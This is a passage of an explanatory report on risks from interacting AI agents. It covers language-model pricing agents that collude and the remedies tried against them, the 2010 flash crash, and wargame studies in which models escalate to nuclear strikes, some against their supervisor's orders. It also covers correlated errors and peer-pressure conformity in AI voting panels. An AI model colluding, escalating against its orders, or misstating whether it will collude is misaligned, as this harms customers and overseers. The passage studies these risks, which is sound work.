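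The theory correctly predicts that impatience and hidden prices weaken collusion. An impatient firm always breaks the agreement, and a firm that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. If a breach in the Cournot market triggers punishment only with probability ρ, then γ must be at least 2.25/(2.25 + 2ρ) for collusion to hold, which is 0.69 when ρ is one half. But with one impatient firm, grim trigger predicts a complete return to competition, and these sellers kept about half of the possible gain, so their collusion was less fragile than the theory implies.

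A patient language model and a Q-learning seller never settled on a stable price. Their final prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning.

Adding sellers brought prices closer to the competitive level, but by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They report prices 36% above that level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all three against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Their demand formula gives lower competitive prices in larger markets: $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against these prices, the increases are 46%, 23% and 15%. The three sellers reached the monopoly price for their market, $2.00, which may have been easier to settle on because it is a round number. The five sellers never settled on a price, and the 15% refers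 to the seller with the lowest price.

In a further check with GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition, making one of two patient sellers impatient lowered the average price from $2.31 to $2.00 but increased the sellers' profits, because the original pair had priced well above the monopoly price of $1.92. If both sellers charged the average price, the change would have raised the collusion index from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

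Lee mixed the cheapest models offered by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination of models. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
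| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

GPT had a negative index despite the highest price in the table, because its sellers drifted far above the monopoly price and lost customers. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle high. Markets with two Gemini sellers were at least as collusive as one would expect from averaging the uniform markets, and only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than expected. With 20 runs per combination, most of the other comparisons are too noisy to rely on individually.

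These high prices don't fit the theory very well, because sellers faced little threat of retaliation for undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut with a price cut of its own only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices lasted partly because the sellers seldom took such opportunities. Agents trained hard on profit would probably find them, and might then compete until prices fell, or learn to punish undercutting effectively. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

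The model that pushed up the price also did not profit the most. In the Gemini–DeepSeek markets, DeepSeek charged less on average than Gemini (1.79 versus 1.85) and took more of the profit. A regulator that looked for the most profitable seller could easily blame the wrong one.

The way a firm deploys a model also affects the prices it sets. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period after seeing the full history, including their rival's prices. When agents instead saw a summary of their own results and chose a mixture of prices to use for the next 25 periods, two of them moved towards competition. Checking the model and its prompt would therefore not be enough to predict its behaviour.

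### Which remedies have worked?

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In the GPT-5 mini experiment, it lowered the price from $2.31 to $1.04, close to the $1 production cost and well below the competitive price of $1.47. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, a written prohibition made no reliable difference. Even where such a prompt works, firms have little reason to use it, especially if it eliminates their profits, and regulators would struggle to check whether they had used it.

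The effects of other changes in wording are equally hard to predict. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, prices hardly changed. Merchants also can't rely on a model to tell them whether it will collude. ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help them collude with other sellers, although a GPT-4 model had colluded in their market.

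None of these experiments changed a model's training. The closest evidence is Anthropic's account, described earlier, of the Claude model that formed cartels, but that account did not come from a controlled comparison.

Penalties change the payoffs. Suppose a firm in the Cournot market that is caught colluding has to repay what it overcharged. At the monopoly price it overcharges by 2 on each of 3 units, so it repays 6. Colluding raises its profit by only 2, so a one-in-three chance of being caught cancels the expected gain from full monopoly. But at those odds the firms could still profit from milder collusion. If each produces 3.5 units, it earns 17.5 and expects to repay about 1.2, which leaves it with more than the 16 it earns by competing. To make every degree of collusion unprofitable, the chance of being caught has to be at least one half, or one sixth if the firm must repay three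 times the overcharge.

Garra tested a scheme of this kind, in which expected damages reduced the agents' payoffs, and prices fell close to the competitive level. The scheme draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, while fixed fines alone don't change it. Adding an active third seller that priced at random worked better, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Both results come from a single language model that was only mildly collusive initially, and its average price was already below the competitive level with the prompt that mentioned undercutting.

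*Institutional AI* tested public rules with sanctions in a Cournot market with two firms and two products, where each firm could make one product more cheaply. Software enforced the rules, which were written in a document. A firm that showed signs of dividing the market first got a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and it could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. With the rules in place, the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

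This is the most impressive result for any remedy here, but the scale measures how far firms specialise, not what customers pay. In the experiment the paper set out to replicate, by Lin and colleagues (2024), firms often made about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. With costs of 40 and 50, the demand formula then gives a price of 57.5, compared with 63.3 in the competitive equilibrium, and profits are almost the same. Yet this would score as severe collusion on the scale. The rules clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but some of the specialisation they discouraged may have been good for customers. The penalties also targeted much the same pattern that the scale measures.

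Regulators could restrict information instead. A US Justice Department settlement with the property software company RealPage targeted the use of competitors' non-public data, and Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. But theory doesn't always favour withholding information from sellers. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that learn demand from noisy sales data. If all of them ignore their rivals' prices and experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between competitive and collusive levels. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account earn more than those that don't, and when all sellers do so, prices become competitive. These sellers maximise only current revenue, so they can't threaten their rivals. Visible prices may therefore promote competition among simple learners but help more far-sighted agents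 collude. Hiding posted prices would also make it harder for customers to shop around.

### Can one have cooperation without collusion?

Suppose the two firms are instead fishing crews on a lake, and each crew's payoff is its own effort times (12 minus their total effort). The payoffs are the same as in the Cournot market, but restraint now protects the fish, and if the crews sell at a fixed world price, no customer pays more. An agent that has learned to hold back on the lake may also hold back in the market, because the two games differ only in how they affect people outside them.

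Research on cooperation can therefore do harm as well as good. Repetition, contracts, mediators and readable code would help a cartel as much as they help the crews, and they would also help AI systems collude when they are supposed to check one another. *Institutional AI* identifies telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

Cheap models already collude with no special training in cooperation and hardly any reasoning, which is one argument that holding back the research would achieve little. But their collusion is clumsy. They overshoot the monopoly price, fail to punish defection, and often do badly in large or mixed groups. Research on cooperation aims to remove these weaknesses by helping different kinds of agents find a good joint outcome and stick to it. Five sellers would probably have had little trouble colluding with enforceable contracts like those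 that worked so well in *CoopEval*.

A more promising reply is to leave agents able to cooperate but use each market's rules to limit what they can cooperate on. Human societies, for example, let firms agree on technical standards but not on prices. Whoever enforces contracts between agents can refuse to enforce price-fixing ones, and damages can make other price-fixing agreements unprofitable. But agents that interact repeatedly can keep prices high without an enforcer, and as Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement. The pricing agents in these experiments never made one, so the law would have to cover outcomes as well as agreements, and courts would need a way to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

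Agents could also give some weight to outsiders. If the two firms' agents jointly maximise profits plus w times the customers' gain, they choose a total output of 12/(2 − w). At w = 0 this is the monopoly output of 6. At w = 1/2 it is 8, the same as under competition, so the agents could cooperate fully without harming customers, and each firm would still earn its competitive profit of 16. The weight has to be about right, because at w = 1 the agents would give the product away. Firms would also have to keep using these agents. A firm that could earn 18 with an agent that gives customers less weight has a reason to switch, unless the penalties for collusion make switching unprofitable.

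## Can game theory help prevent automated crashes and escalation?

Sellers that overcharge cause harm slowly, and a regulator can often correct it later. Trading programs and automated weapons can react to one another within seconds, before anyone understands what is happening.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in less than an hour. The two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the trigger to one investor, who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge a holding of shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's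 trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture trade at one cent, while the E-mini is already recovering |
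| About 2:52 | The program finishes |

The market was fragile before the program started. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed no single culprit and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought at first and then sold what they had bought, often to one another. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* points out that the higher volume made the selling program sell faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

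A little arithmetic shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose other business produces a volume of B contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times. If the program sold s contracts in the last minute, it sells this many in the next:

0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × s]

The program's sales settle at about 10% of B with no resales, 20% with five, and 47% with eight. If k, the number of resales, is above about 10.1, each sale causes more than one further sale, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. These values of k are only illustrations. The loop doesn't require any trader to outwit another.

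The pause seems to have worked. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. But CME designed the pause, and one event can't show what would have happened without it. Still, the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes while prices were recovering, so the market could absorb the order once buyers had returned.

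Share trading had no such common pause. CME Group also said that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, orders moved to other venues, where prices kept dropping.

### Agents that keep chasing each other

Agents that learn can create a different kind of instability. In Matching Pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins 1 from Odd if the sides match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they don't. If both show heads, Odd does better by switching to tails. Even then does better by switching to tails too, after which Odd does better by returning to heads. When Even follows, both are showing heads again. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, showing heads half the time.

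Learning in small steps doesn't get them there. Let x be the probability that Even shows heads minus the probability that it shows tails, and let y be the same for Odd. Even's expected payoff is xy and Odd's is −xy. Suppose each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in the direction that raises its payoff, with step size h:

new x = x + hy  
new y = y − hx

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The squared distance from it, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + h² with every step, so the players spiral outwards unless they start at the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't turn it inwards. Over a full lap, each player still shows heads about half the time, so an observer who looked only at averages would think they had settled at the equilibrium.

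A slight pull towards the centre fixes this. If h is 0.1 and each player also shrinks its number by 1% at every step, the squared distance is multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the players converge. But the designer has to know where the equilibrium is and get both sides to accept the pull. Hammond and colleagues list cycles and feedback loops among the risks from agents that adapt to one another, and suggest monitoring and regulating such systems.

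The flash crash was probably not a cycle of this kind. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on the exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. They apparently followed their usual rules in unusual conditions, rather than adapting to each other's strategies. The selling program was even less strategic, because it ignored the price. Incentives mattered somewhat, since a trader holding a falling contract wants to sell before the others do, but most of the loop was mechanical.

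An engineer could have broken that loop without game theory, by making the program stop below a certain price. Game theory is more useful for designing the pauses, because traders react to them. Traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts, and if only one exchange pauses, they can sell on another. In June 2010, US regulators began testing a rule that dealt with the second problem by stopping trading in an S&P 500 share on all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

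### Chicken and the value of committing first

Military escalation is more strategic. Clifton gives these payoffs for Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two of the equilibria, one player swerves and the other drives on, and each player would rather be the one driving on. In the third, each player independently drives on with a probability of 10%, so they crash in 1% of games. Against such an opponent, driving on has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and swerving has the same expected payoff, so neither player gains by changing.

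The first player to visibly throw away its steering wheel gets 1, because the other would rather lose 1 than 10. If both do it at the same moment, neither can swerve and each loses 10. Suppose there is a probability r that the opponent has already committed, unseen, and that otherwise it will swerve. The expected payoff is then 1 − 11r for committing and −r for swerving, so committing is better only if r is below 10%. Faster systems make r harder to judge, because each side has less time to notice what the other has done.

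### Automated deterrence

A state that sets up a machine to retaliate automatically gives up its option to back down. Suppose two states each own a province that the other could seize. The attacker would gain 1 and the owner would lose 1, while a war would make each of them lose 10. A leader who had just lost a province would make things worse by starting a war over it, so the threat to do so is not believable. An automatic system makes it believable. But if the system also has a 5% chance of starting a war by mistake, each state loses 0.5 on average from that risk.

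| | Column has no machine | Column has a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Row has no machine** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| **Row has a machine** | 0.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states build the machine and each gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get if neither built it. Both still have an incentive to build it as long as the chance of a mistaken war is below 10%, which is a very high error rate for a weapon.

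Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because humans have less control over them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still contribute to a war by advising those humans. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

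### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attacks, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios. The nations' military capacity rose with every model, and no model showed a significant decline in escalation in any scenario.

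GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without an initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but each simulation included hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

Newer models have not been consistently less prone to escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 later models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

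Payne's simulation is closer to Chicken. Two models led rival nuclear powers through 21 games in all. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the two did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how far each model went, as a share of its own games:

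| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side that had chosen it. However, GPT-5.2 had already picked extreme actions in both cases. It used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles the way cooperation breaks down near a known last round, but Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways.

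The models' threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A designer who relied on the standard prediction for Chicken, that a believable threat should make the other side swerve, would have expected much more backing down.

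Models look more restrained when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, in many versions. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

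The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. Doctrine is a weaker explanation for the results of an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In that test, each side could stop an attack on its own city by destroying a missile battery, which would kill as many enemy civilians as it saved of its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, and never struck the United States when it played China.

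Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the risk of retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed side in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win. Even when their side was certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the prompt was in Japanese.

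### Do the simulations measure the models or the games?

In game theory, launching is the rational move in Touchent's game for a player whose only goal is to win, so the models that launched were following their prompt. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that much of the escalation in other studies also comes from the prompt. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute repeatedly avoided war, even after one received new tactical weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

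Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is largely about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also object that we can learn about models from a game between them, but very little about how human leaders would behave.

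That objection is right, but the games are still relevant to the safety of AI agents because they measure how those agents behave. League and Dawson's explanation doesn't make the results reassuring either, since a military would presumably give its agents objectives. The bigger weakness is that most of these experiments don't compare models with humans. Payne cites one that does, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that such wargames can expose failures in a model, but that passing one doesn't show the model is safe to use.

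### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for pauses, though all of it comes from markets. Exchanges still use them. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute halt outside US trading hours if a contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody can impose a pause on two hostile states, and a state that pauses alone may fear that the other will use the time to attack.

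Requiring a human decision before an irreversible step is more practical and can preserve deterrence. Suppose the retaliation system in the example above must ask a person, who approves retaliation with probability a. The attacker's expected payoff from seizing the province is then (1 − a) − 10a = 1 − 11a, which is negative once a exceeds 1/11. A 10% chance of retaliation is therefore enough to deter the attack, if the attacker believes in it. If the person also catches nine out of ten false alarms, the average loss from each machine falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

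Human approval has historical support. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast recalled Cold War near misses in which automated systems failed and people who paused to think prevented disaster. Those people doubted their machines, but Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers may come to follow an agent's advice with minimal deliberation, which would make their approval a formality.

Limits on commitment power would go further and ban the retaliation machines. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on such limits. States might want them because, in the table, both would get 0 instead of −1. A promise would not be enough, since a state that secretly kept its machine would get 0.5. Both sides would need inspections, and a ban would have to allow useful commitments such as contracts. None of the simulations tested such limits. Even within one government, the rules can be unclear. In September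 2025, the nuclear expert Jon Wolfsthal said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command.

In theory, players can avoid crashes by agreeing to follow a shared signal. In Chicken, a public coin toss could decide who swerves. A player told to swerve would lose 10 instead of 1 by disobeying, and a player told to drive on would give up 1 by swerving, so both should obey. They then never crash, and each averages 0 instead of the −0.1 they get by randomising separately. Clifton describes a similar idea for a disputed territory. If both sides trust the same war simulator, they can award the territory according to a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

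Such a signal has to come from a source that neither side controls. In Payne's games, the models' actions matched their own announcements about 70% of the time on average. Claude mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once a crisis turned nuclear. A message explaining that an attack was an accident is also unreliable, because a state that had attacked on purpose would send the same message.

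## What goes wrong when AI agents decide as a group?

Rival states and traders each choose for themselves. Many AI systems instead combine the answers of several agents into one decision. The usual argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who also gave his name to the Condorcet winner. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are, which has probability

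10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 agents the figure is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding agents lowers that further. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: the voters choose between two options by majority, they are equally competent and more often right than wrong, and they are not influenced by each other or by anything outside.

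Larger majorities are also more likely to be right. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)^d) if each agent is right 70% of the time. For five agents, that gives 99% for a unanimous vote, 93% for 4–1 and 70% for 3–2, which is no better than a single agent.

### When agents make the same mistakes

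AI agents are unlikely to make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose a quarter of all questions are trick questions, and each agent has a 90% chance of getting an ordinary question right but only a 10% chance on a trick question. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five agents is right only about 75% of the time. Voting corrects most errors on ordinary questions but makes a wrong answer to a trick question almost certain.

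A thousand agents would do no better. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as such a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions its members are more likely to get wrong than right, which is 25% here. A large group can do worse than one agent. If each agent is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and 32.5% of the time on the rest, one agent scores 70% and a very large group scores 60%.

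Copies of one model are a hard case for group decisions because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Random sampling makes their answers vary, but this helps only when the model is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, a majority vote among a hundred copies will almost certainly be wrong.

Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their errors are still correlated. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of r, the group is worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine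 judges were worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave these methods access to the correct answers.

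People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found two effective votes when the models had to pick the better of two AI responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because good forecasters all miss when something unlikely happens. More worryingly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. As models improve, adding more of them to a vote may therefore help less, even if each vote is more reliable.

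### Whoever runs more copies gets more votes

Copies cause a different problem when the agents have different principals. If every agent has one vote, a firm that runs six copies can outvote five firms that run one each. Human elections prevent this by registering voters, but an agent is cheap to copy and can easily appear under a new name. (Near-duplicate options can distort some votes in a similar way.)

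A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under several identities. Such rules exist, but they can take almost no account of how many voters support each option. Suppose a rule chooses between A and B using only the ballots. If 99 ballots for A gave it a better chance than one ballot would, a lone supporter of A would gain by voting 99 times. If they gave A a worse chance, 99 genuine supporters would do better if all but one abstained. So the number of ballots for A cannot matter, as long as there is at least one, and the same is true for B. For example, the rule could choose an option that everyone backs and otherwise toss a coin, but then it would treat a vote of 99 to 1 the same as a vote of 1 to 1.

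A designer needs information from outside the ballots to make a majority vote meaningful. One option is to check which principal each agent acts for and give each principal a single vote. Another is to charge for every identity, though this favours those who can afford to pay. Within one company's own system, duplicates are easy to identify because the operator knows which agents are copies. But identity checks don't address shared errors. If ten firms honestly deploy the same model, they get ten votes even though their agents' opinions are nearly identical.

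### Agents that see one another's answers

Agents can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers, even if they all reason well. Suppose agents answer in turn, and each sees all earlier answers and has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two agents say yes, the third should say yes even when its own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Later agents then can't infer the third agent's evidence from its answer, so the fourth agent and everyone after it are in the same position as the third.

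Economists call this an information cascade. If agents break ties by following their own evidence, a cascade starts once one answer leads by two, and it is right with probability 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84. A queue of a thousand agents is therefore about as reliable as five agents that answer separately.

Language models often follow a majority when they have little reason to. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one agent decides after reading the answers and arguments of five peers, some of which were secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The paper tested six models, none newer than the GPT-4o generation. Most withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading, and Gemma 3 12B scored below 10% when all five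 were. Longer arguments and more capable adversaries lowered accuracy further.

An agent that regards its peers as equally competent has good reason to doubt its own view when three of the five disagree with it. But if it only counts how many disagree, it adds little to a simple vote, which would fail when about the same number of agents are wrong.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, studied panels that screen content. Six small open models labelled items from six datasets as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message from six invented peers. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. The table shows how often harmless items were flagged:

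| Condition | Average reviewer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers call the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms when the reviewers worked alone or the peers abstained, but increased them when the peers pressured the reviewers. The peers' message made most reviewers wrong more often than right, so majority voting amplified their errors, the opposite of the jury theorem's usual result. A calculation that treats the reviewers' errors as independent also predicts a false-alarm rate of 100% for the panel, which means that the failure arose in the reviewers' individual judgments, before the votes were counted.

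When peers disagreed with them, the reviewers switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. As a result, the panel's rate of missed harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. This bias towards caution is still a problem, because a safety panel that flags every harmless item gives its users no information. Even peers that abstained raised the false-alarm rate, so these models are unusually easy to sway. Among newer models, the same kind of message overturned 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's correct "safe" verdicts and 12% to 58% of GPT-5.4 mini's, depending on the dataset.

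### Conformity in larger groups

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, all copies of one model, that each held one of two opinions. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose its own again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the choices. The probability of choosing the first opinion was

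1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

The group's current lean, m, ranges from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The model's own preference is h, and β measures how strongly the model conforms to the group.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. In a group where 94% hold the second opinion, it chooses the second 94% of the time, so the group keeps the second opinion even though its members prefer the first. A group can get stuck this way only when β is above 1 and h is small enough, below about 0.27 when β is 2. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model, and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

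An attacker can exploit the trap by adding agents that never change their minds. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of them to a group of 50 Gemma agents discussing a question about gender classification. The group switched sides and stayed there after the newcomers left. On renewable energy, where the model's preference was stronger, the group returned to its original view even after they added 225 such agents. In some cases, adding a number equal to less than 10% of the group would be enough to cause a lasting switch. A minority that posts more than its share could have the same effect without any extra members, because agents respond to the opinions they see.

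These agents had an unusually strong reason to conform. The prompt included only other agents' opinions, without reminding them of their own, and required an answer without reasoning. Some questions were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs. Agents with their own evidence might conform less. However, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) reports that agents carrying out tasks in groups also conformed without being told to, and that safeguards on individual agents didn't prevent it.

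The size of a group can also change its decision. In the experiments in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), randomly paired agents each named one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history.

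GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Groups could also reverse an individual agent's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

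Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but they mean a mismatch between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values. Neither word was the right answer, but the result is still a useful warning about the jury theorem, because a larger group became more predictable for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A developer who tests ten agents may also learn little about how a thousand would behave.

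### Cheating that spreads

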